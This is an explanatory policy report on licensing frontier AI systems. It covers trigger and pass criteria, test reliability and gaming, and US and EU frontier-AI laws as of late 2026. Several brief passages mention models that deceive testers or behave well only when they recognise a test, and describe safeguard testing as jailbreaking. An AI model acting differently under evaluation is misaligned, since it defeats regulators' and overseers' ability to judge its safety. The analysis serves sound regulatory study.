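# Licensing advanced AI systems: choosing criteria, testing performance and revising the rules after incidents

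## What an AI licence is and what it can depend on

An AI licence is permission from a public authority to train, use or release an artificial intelligence system, where doing so without permission is illegal. Governments license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks in this way. Licence holders in those industries usually also have to report to the government periodically and follow safety rules while they operate, and they can lose their licence for breaking those rules.

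A licensing law for AI must specify which developers or systems need permission and what they must show to get it. These requirements can depend on the developer (its revenue, for example), the class of system (its purpose or the computing power used to develop it), or the system's performance in tests. These criteria do not always cover the same systems. Lawmakers may revise the law after an accident, a breach or a near miss, changing who needs permission, which tests apply or what powers the regulator has.

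The United States had no general federal licence of this kind in late November 2026. *United States*, Tam's survey of the country's rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), describes several bipartisan bills in Congress that would impose duties, including evaluation before deployment. None had become law.

### How a licence differs from registration, audit and review

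With a licence, the authority decides before the activity starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, contrasts this with enforcement by a supervisory authority, which can fine a company or shut it out of a market only after the company has broken a rule. People also confuse licensing with several weaker tools that resemble it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international comparison, counts "deployment approval, licensing or filing requirements" as one item, although having filed a form is very different from waiting for a permit.

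Registration gives the authority a list of names. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to register on a state portal, and the state may take action against those that fail to, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A registered company can then release a model without waiting for approval. Notification requires the company to report more, such as the start of a training run, a test result or an incident. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A duty to report does not by itself give officials the power to hold back a model.

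In an audit, an outsider checks whether a company has followed a standard or its own plan. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an auditor that a government licenses or registers to check developers' safety claims. A model can stay on sale even after a damning audit. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that audits and model cards, in which developers describe their products, provide information about a system, but regulators and insurers need to know whether it may operate in a given place, for a given purpose and under given conditions.

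In a voluntary review, the government tests a model with the developer's agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, works on this basis. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available to CAISI for testing before release since 2024. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for another voluntary review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) points out that the order expressly avoids authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute authorising it.

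A government has de facto licensing when it can stop a release in practice even though no law requires permission. Critics with different politics say the United States now has it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, after the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, described the administration's later framework as voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objected that officials had kept a way to block or withdraw models without any clear threshold. A company facing such a power has no published rule to meet. Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released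 its framework in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 combine registration, licensing and prohibition. They would add 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export-control catalogue. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register before exporting any of the 40, which in ChinaTalk's reading gives Beijing better data for deciding what to license.

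Some licences depend on testing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way. A government can also make firms report test results without using them to decide on approval, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, did for developers of certain large models. When approval depends on test results, a firm tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's bar for launching a product is probably higher than its own. It also follows the regulator's methods, because its application depends on them. A firm that expects to launch more products has a further reason to stay in good standing with the regulator. According to Carpenter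 and Ezell, most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the experiments before the decision.

### What a government can license

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. The weights start random. Training adjusts them, often over several months and on enormous amounts of data, until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

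*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the work into setting up the computing cluster, training the model and deploying it, and a government could license any of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A simpler design would grant one licence before development begins, with conditions that last through training and release. Or the government could require a licence only for deployment but refuse it to a developer that had trained the model carelessly. Anderljung and colleagues add that a licence can cover either an activity or an entity, so a company might need approval for itself, for each model, or for both.

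Most high-risk industries are licensed at the point of sale, and the closest equivalent for AI is a check before release. Smith objects that a developer with poor security could lose a powerful model to another state during training, before a regulator had received any application for release. Anderljung and colleagues also worry about internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Companies use new models internally and have paid crowdworkers to try them out, and some models may never go on sale because the developer intends to sell only what they produce. A licence required only for release would not address either concern. Some existing rules apply earlier. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins have to register, pass a security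 assessment and accept inspections.

A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests through a website. It can then still change the model or switch it off. It can also publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone can download and modify these open weights, and no regulator can recall the copies.

A licensing scheme also has to define what it licenses. Carpenter and Ezell write that in drug regulation the unit is the molecule, even more than the firm, and that the law helps to define that unit. They give the difficulty of defining the product as one reason why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly. An AI model changes after release as the developer updates it and customers connect it to new tools or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). A regulator has to decide how much change turns an approved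 model into a new one.

### Who must apply, and what they must show

The trigger criterion decides which developers or systems must go through the licensing regime. The pass criterion decides whether an applicant gets or keeps permission. A legislature could require every company above a certain revenue to apply, then judge each model entirely on test results. It could also use a test to find the models that matter, then require only a safety plan from their developers. The strength of a criticism can depend on which criterion it addresses. The objection that revenue is a poor guide to danger is serious against a law that grants licences based on revenue, but weaker against one that uses revenue only to spare small firms the paperwork.

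A developer-based criterion concerns the company's revenue, its research spending or how it organises its safety work. New York's law, which is not a licensing law, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A licensing law could use the same threshold.

A category-based criterion sorts systems into classes by features such as training compute, training cost or intended use. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the US reporting threshold under Executive Order 14110 was ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes both figures as proxies for capability, which regulators want to know but cannot measure directly.

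A performance-based test measures what the system itself does. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that Executive Order 14409 uses one such test, a classified benchmark of skill in cyberattack and defence, to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

Finally, a management-based requirement makes a developer write a safety plan and follow it, but sets no result that the system must reach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks. A developer can comply with a rule like this even if its model would do badly in a test, unless the plan committed the developer to a better result.

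A model can do well in one kind of performance test and badly in another. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance whether it could help someone without training to make a biological weapon. Other tests examine how the model behaves, including whether it reliably does what its user or developer intends and whether it deceives the people testing it. A third kind tests safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from getting at a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, checking customers' identities, restricting fine-tuning and monitoring use. These tests consist largely of trying to jailbreak the model, which means writing prompts that get around its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites weapon-building instructions as an example of what a jailbreak can draw out. Where the weights are open, users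 can change the model itself, and restrictions on the developer's own servers no longer prevent misuse.

Anderljung and colleagues sketched how test results could guide decisions about releasing a model. If the model is extremely unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later enhancement, the developer releases it without extra restrictions. If assessors find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer releases it under close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and takes more care over who receives the weights. Their example of a harder case is an assistant that can help develop vaccines but, without strong safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. The developer may release it for safe uses, with safeguards that have been rigorously assessed for reliability. If a model's severe risks cannot be reduced with enough confidence, the developer does not release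 it and should consider deleting it.

### The proposals of 2023

AI licensing entered American politics on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He suggested "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Washington Times, 2023). Asked for specifics, he said he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treated this answer as the centrepiece of his testimony. Under his proposal, whether a model needed a licence would depend on its capabilities, but he did not say how to measure them. AIwire (2023) reported that some observers were disdainful and other AI experts were pleased. Altman later changed his message. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to stick with what had worked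 and avoid "a silly mistake" (Fortune, 2025).

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July 2023 and was more cautious than its reputation as a founding text of AI licensing might suggest. They wrote that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that it might well be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023. They also warned that early rules could lock in immature methods, that a regulator short of expertise could fall under the industry's influence, and that compliance costs could entrench the largest companies. They suggested that licensing should first apply to models trained on a very large amount of compute, with the rule refined later because better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less. To decide whether a model passes, they wanted assessments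 of dangerous capability and controllability, with outside experts checking the results. Their design therefore uses a category to decide whom to examine and relies mainly on performance to decide who passes. It also includes management duties, such as keeping a register of safety incidents.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for a US AI law. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office proposes an independent oversight body to license companies that develop either of two categories of model: "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Most of the conditions are management-based. A company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, data governance, incident reporting and testing before deployment, and the oversight body could audit it. The framework sets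 no test result that a model must achieve. The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, goes further on this point. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as barring a model's commercial deployment until the model meets set safety criteria.

### What it means to identify unsafe systems better

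All these designs are meant to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. They can fail by letting an unsafe system through (a false negative) or by stopping a safe one (a false positive). One approach is better than another at identifying unsafe systems if it catches more of them early enough for someone to act, while keeping the number of false positives tolerable. The limit on false positives is necessary because a regulator could avoid all false negatives by refusing every application.

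Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers finish 100 models in a year and that 5 are unsafe. A revenue trigger requires developers to submit 39 of the 100 for testing, including 4 of the unsafe ones. The fifth comes from a small company. Testing then stops 3 of the 4, along with 3 safe models, so the regime has 2 false negatives and 3 false positives. A better test could have caught the unsafe model that passed, but not the small company's model, because nobody had to submit it. Mistakes in the trigger and mistakes in the pass criterion also have different consequences. If the trigger needlessly covers a safe model, its developer has to apply for a licence and go through some testing, whereas failing that model keeps a useful product off the market.

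How many false positives to tolerate is a political judgement that depends on how bad the harm from a missed system would be. "Unsafe" also needs a careful definition. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to the model raises the risk of harm significantly above what it would be without the model. On that view, a model that repeats widely available facts about a weapon adds little danger, and the same model can become more or less safe as other tools and defences improve.

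How early a warning must come depends on the kind of danger. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still withdraw it when a warning comes after release, though perhaps not before someone has done harm. With open weights, the warning has to come before publication, because the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. If the danger is theft of the model or the developer's own use of it, even a correct verdict on the day of release is too late, because either can happen earlier.

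## What theory says a regulator can learn from a proxy and from a test

To stop a dangerous model before it harms anyone, a regulator has to judge it by something observable in advance. The regulator can use a proxy (a feature that tends to accompany danger, such as training compute), test the model itself, or examine how the developer manages risk. Well before anyone proposed licensing AI, scholars of regulation had worked out when each of these is a sound basis for a rule.

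### Rules about means, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by the stage of a firm's work that they target. A technology-based rule requires the firm to install certain equipment or follow certain steps. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule targets planning. The firm must identify its hazards, decide how to control them and monitor whether the controls work.

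In their account, the choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the results it cares about, and on how much the regulated firms differ from one another and change over time. If results are cheap to measure, a performance rule is workable and generally costs less than prescribing the means, because each firm can find its own cheapest method. If firms have similar operations and stable technology, the government can identify a good method once and require all of them to use it. Management-based rules make most sense where results are hard to measure and firms differ.

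Meat processing is one of their examples. Plants vary, and an inspector cannot detect bacteria by looking at a carcass and smelling it. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to find the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and keep records. The department also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, but these tests would not be enough on their own, because the number of samples is limited and meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results arrive.

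Rules that prescribe how to build a system suit AI poorly. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, observe that engineers have used the same type of neural network for language, vision and protein folding, and that slight changes in the training data can alter what a model does. No regulator could therefore write down the correct way to build a model. Performance standards suit narrow uses of AI better than general-purpose models. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), they accept that an AI-assisted car brake should pass the same test as any other brake. A general-purpose model has too many uses for this approach. For example, a model that takes restaurant orders may be harmless until the restaurant lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies.

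Coglianese and Crum would therefore rely mainly on management duties. They cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and less foodborne illness after governments imposed such duties in other fields. Those harms are common enough to count, so the studies provide less evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. Coglianese and Crum's argument also covers all kinds of AI, whereas a licensing regime for frontier models would cover only a few developers and a short list of severe dangers. Although a regulator cannot test every use of a model, it can test for a specific danger, such as whether the model can find and exploit software flaws.

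Coglianese and Lazer also count a result as measurable if the government can project it accurately from a proxy, as it can project carbon dioxide emissions from certain inputs. Training compute would work equally well as a proxy if it predicted danger as reliably.

Management duties that only make firms act on what they find can reduce how much they find out, as Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a calculation. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a safety study will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will do it if it costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million on it. The average value then falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study. The law therefore has to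 require the study as well, and give the regulator enough access and expertise to judge whether the firm did it properly.

### Why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell find that approval regulation, with its compulsory tests and veto, worked for medicines because many conditions were met. The product and the firm behind it are identifiable. The regulator sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the firm does. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is difficult, partly because health insurers generally pay only for listed products. The harms are also familiar. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and have measurements and statistical models for it. Trials also usually enrol enough patients to detect side effects.

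Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. The product is hard to define, both because a regulator must decide when an updated model counts as new and because customers use the same model in different forms. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a regulator can pool their experience to learn how risky it is. But two customers may fine-tune a model differently and connect it to different tools. A regulator may then learn little about one version from an accident with the other, so evidence accumulates slowly even when the model is widely used.

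Uncertainty about harm is a more basic problem. The economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI is worse, because some of the possible events are ones no one has thought of. Testers look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests to examine how institutions would cope with a severe shock, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave well when someone is testing it.

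How much this matters depends on what the licence is for. No set of tests can assure a regulator that a model is safe in general. But a regulator that wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular kind of cyberattack can set up a realistic target and see whether the model can attack it. The regulator would still be uncertain how many people would misuse the skill and how much damage they would do.

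Carpenter and Ezell say that theirs is not an impossibility result. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, during which the regulator learned which measurements it could trust. It now approves many drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that stand in for what patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival. These are proxies used within a testing regime, and decades of clinical research help regulators judge them. Nobody has a comparable record linking a model's test scores to later harm. Building one takes experience, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst outcomes might occur before regulators have learned what they need to know.

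### The argument for regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law cover companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They address what should trigger regulation but leave open what a covered company would have to do, which could be anything from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of a nuclear power station.

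The argument for using R&D spending as a criterion starts from the claim that training compute is a failing proxy. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it has more computing power and time to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Compute is also getting harder to count, because officials would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and restarted. These problems weaken the case for compute, but it would take evidence to show that R&D spending tracks danger more closely. Spending is also a more distant proxy, since it measures what a company paid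 rather than what it built, and accountants would have to decide which research counts.

A law could skip proxies and name the dangerous properties directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still dispute what those properties are and how to measure them, and that they may emerge during training, when measurement is hardest. A developer that comes under the law only when it finds a danger also has a reason not to look for one. This incentive is real and has the same form as the one in Coglianese and Lazer's safety study, but it depends on the developer being free to choose whether to look. If every developer above some low threshold has to submit its models for testing, none of them can avoid the law by not looking. The incentive therefore supports using a proxy to decide who must apply, but a regulator could still use test results to decide who passes. In a note, Ball and Ramakrishnan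 themselves allow that it might be reasonable to impose duties on a developer whose system clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's next premise is that many risks do not belong to any single model. A rival state could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A developer could run dozens of small models together, none of which would reach a threshold alone. Danger might also come from combining a model that acts capably without supervision with a much weaker one that has absorbed unpublished data about biological weapons. Testing one model at a time would miss most of these risks. This is a persuasive reason to extend a company's duties to its security and internal conduct, but it does not settle what should bring a company under the law in the first place. As Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, a law could cover any company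 that has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulate the whole company.

They also argue that a rule about companies need not define a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities, whatever it calls its products, and report in between if it makes a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. That works well for disclosure. But a licence to release something has to specify what the developer may release, and a regulator that relies on test results has to know whether they apply to the version now on sale. The pass criterion therefore still needs a definition of a new model, even if the trigger does not.

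Ball and Ramakrishnan also favor their trigger because companies change more slowly than models. Legislators without technical training can follow who spends billions, and a high threshold spares start-ups and lets a small regulator concentrate on a few firms. A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating connected companies as one. A more serious problem is a dangerous model from a company that really is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. That may be true, but a regulator applying those rules would not find the small company's model.

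Finally, they appeal to precedent. The United States regulates drugs product by product, but it regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system resembles a bank because its safety depends on continuous monitoring. But according to Carpenter and Ezell, American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures about each bank every quarter. If a law adopted the trigger used for banks without creating similar capacity, the regulator would learn only what developers chose to report.

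### The case against requiring approval at all

Some critics reject any form of approval before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, and he compared it to drug approval. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called this the wrong response to legitimate concerns about cybersecurity.

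Castro objects to the comparison because models are information products, closer to publications than to drugs, and American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it beforehand. He adds that developers release models every few months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Officials who can delay a product can also use that power for political ends, he argues, so companies would compete on their standing with the regulator. Foreign developers would keep developing models, and anyone could download their open-weight ones. Castro thinks the underlying problem is that critical systems already run on insecure and outdated software. He would improve that software and give CAISI more money for its voluntary testing.

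Supporters of approval have answers to some of these objections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring government approval for training a model, releasing its weights and offering access through the developer's servers, and concludes that such a regime would be constitutional. It reasons, among other things, that developers would have to argue for a model's safety before development began and that Congress could let agencies adapt the detailed rules. The comparison with publishing is also less convincing for a model that can break into a computer by itself than for one that only writes text.

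The length of aircraft reviews is weak evidence of how long a review designed for software would take. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes evaluations during training as well as after it, so that a regulator would already have some evidence when a developer applied. If the results were unsatisfactory at the release stage, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing outright.

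The danger of political misuse is harder to dismiss. A published pass mark would give a company grounds to challenge a refusal, which it lacks when officials block models without a stated threshold. But somebody has to set the mark, and with harms as uncertain as Carpenter and Ezell describe, that will take a good deal of judgement. Carpenter and Ezell also share part of Castro's worry about foreign developers, because they expect an approval regime to have limited effect without some agreement between countries. Without one, the effect of a national regime depends on how far ahead the country's own developers are. If their models are a year ahead of anything abroad, holding one back gives up to a year to repair vulnerable software, which Castro wants done anyway.

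### A worked example

This invented example compares a proxy with a test. Developers produce 200 models a year, of which 10 are unsafe. A trigger based on a proxy selects 30 models, including 9 of the unsafe ones. A test catches 70% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The regulator could ban every model the trigger selects, test all 200, or test only the 30. Any fractional numbers of models are averages over many such years.

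| Rule | Unsafe models stopped | Unsafe models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all 30 selected models | 9 | 1 | 21 |
| Test all 200 and stop those that fail | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Test the 30 and stop those that fail | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

Testing every model does badly. With a 10% error rate, the test wrongly stops 19 of the 190 safe models and catches only 7 unsafe ones. When unsafe models are rare, most of the alarms from a fairly good test are false. If the trigger first removes 169 of the safe models, the test wrongly stops only about 2 of the remaining 21. Three-quarters of the models that the combined rule stops are unsafe, compared with about a quarter when the regulator tests everything and 30% under the ban.

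The combined rule also misses more unsafe models than the other rules, because either the proxy or the test can miss one. The ban stops 2.7 more unsafe models than the combined rule does, but also 18.9 more safe ones, or 7 safe models for each additional unsafe one. A government that thinks a missed model would be more than seven times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the ban. Refusing seven safe models to stop one unsafe one would be absurd if the unsafe model were only an annoying chatbot, but might be easily justified if it could help someone start a pandemic.

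These results depend heavily on the trigger. Suppose it still selects 30 models, but these include only 5 of the 10 unsafe ones. The combined rule then stops 3.5 unsafe models on average, half as many as testing every model would, and even a perfect test would stop only 5. The example also assumes that the test works as well on the selected models as on the rest. If the trigger selects the most capable models, and those are better at recognising a test, the second-stage catch rate will be below 70%.

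### What a clean test result proves

A 70% catch rate is plausible only for dangers that appear fairly often. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does the dangerous thing. If the runs are independent and the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%.

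A failure rate far below 1% may still be unacceptable. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has only about a 3% chance of failing in 300 test runs, but if customers send it a million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The department that samples meat for *Salmonella* has the same difficulty, which is one reason why the plants must also have a plan.

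More runs help only if they resemble real use. Skilled testers usually search instead for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, which can expose a rare fault far sooner than random sampling. But when they find nothing, the formula no longer gives a failure rate for ordinary customers, because the testers did not choose their inputs as customers would. And if the model can distinguish tests from real use, even 30,000 runs may show only how it behaves in tests.

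If a model builds a working cyberattack in a capability test, that proves it can do so, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a more persistent user with better tools might succeed with the same model. Tests are therefore better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out, which is what a regulator needs to do if it grants licences based on test results.

### How applicants adapt

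Real applicants read the rules and change what they do, which the calculations so far have not taken into account. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep their models just below a compute threshold. One way to do this is to rely more on computing power at the time of use. A spending threshold encourages creative accounting. Under a management rule, a company can write an impressive plan and avoid studies whose results might oblige it to do something expensive.

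Firms may respond to tests in the same way. Coglianese and Crum warn that firms may find ways to score well while doing less about the underlying problem, as the makers of some diesel cars did with emissions tests. An AI developer can do this without cheating so deliberately. If it knows the questions, it can train the model to refuse exactly those requests, but the model may still comply when someone phrases them differently. In the invented example, an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing on one attempt. If the developer can resubmit it without making it safer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass rises to 51% after two attempts and 66% after three. A regulator therefore has to limit retakes or ask what the developer changed between them.

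*Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, tries to build developers' self-interest into the licence by treating it as a kind of bet on the model's compliance. The regulator offers a menu of bets designed so that none is worth taking for a developer whose model does not comply. Developers with compliant models apply and the others stay away, so the regulator does not have to know in advance which models comply. Because the menu is infinite and would be hard to choose from, the paper uses statistical hypothesis testing to construct licences that would work in practice. Such a scheme still needs evidence that separates compliant models from the rest, and a penalty large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

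A simpler defence is for the regulator to publish the dangers it tests for and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, much as school examiners do, and replace them regularly. Developers then know the standard but cannot rehearse the answers. The drawback is that a developer that fails and believes the test was wrong cannot check the verdict itself. An independent reviewer with access to the questions would have to check it, and keep them secret too.

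## Laws and bills that select by company size or training compute

When deciding whom to cover, most legislators have avoided the difficulties of testing by relying on things they can count, such as the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of the company that made it. Four such laws existed in December 2026, one in the European Union and three in American states. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Several federal proposals in the United States would go further, but only Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter would create true licences. It was not yet a bill.

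### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its unusual characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

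The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. European law therefore treats compute only as evidence of capability, which both the developer and the Commission can counter with better evidence.

The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but doesn't need anyone's approval to put it on the market. Under Article 93, the Commission can later request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission needs a reason to use this power, whereas a licensing authority can simply withhold its consent.

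### California, New York and Illinois

California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 and New York adopted the RAISE Act that December. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two laws differed markedly until a March 2026 amendment brought New York's into line with California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated.

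They share a two-step trigger. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The compute threshold is ten times the European one. Because it is fixed, a developer above it can't avoid the rules by arguing that its model is harmless, and officials can't designate a dangerous model below it.

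Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms that New York, too, requires this report from developers that are not large. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in these states, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

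Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but the company sets the thresholds itself. Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* observes that New York relied on transparency instead of prescribing technical safeguards. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, in Illinois up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones.

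Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's requirements for its framework and disclosures, so a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass. If a company fails the audit, the Act does not require it to withdraw a model.

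From January 2027, Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, even though operating without it is illegal, because the Act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting a statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

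### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The bill was rewritten in November, but the July text is the most detailed federal scheme of this kind.

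In the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size. The lowest tier covers anyone who trains a model above a compute threshold, which is 10^26 operations according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An earlier House draft used annual revenue alone, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

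Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights would count as one even if nobody was hurt, whereas Illinois requires a death or injury. Large developers would also need a safety framework, an annual audit and a filed disclosure statement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so large developers would have less freedom than under the state laws.

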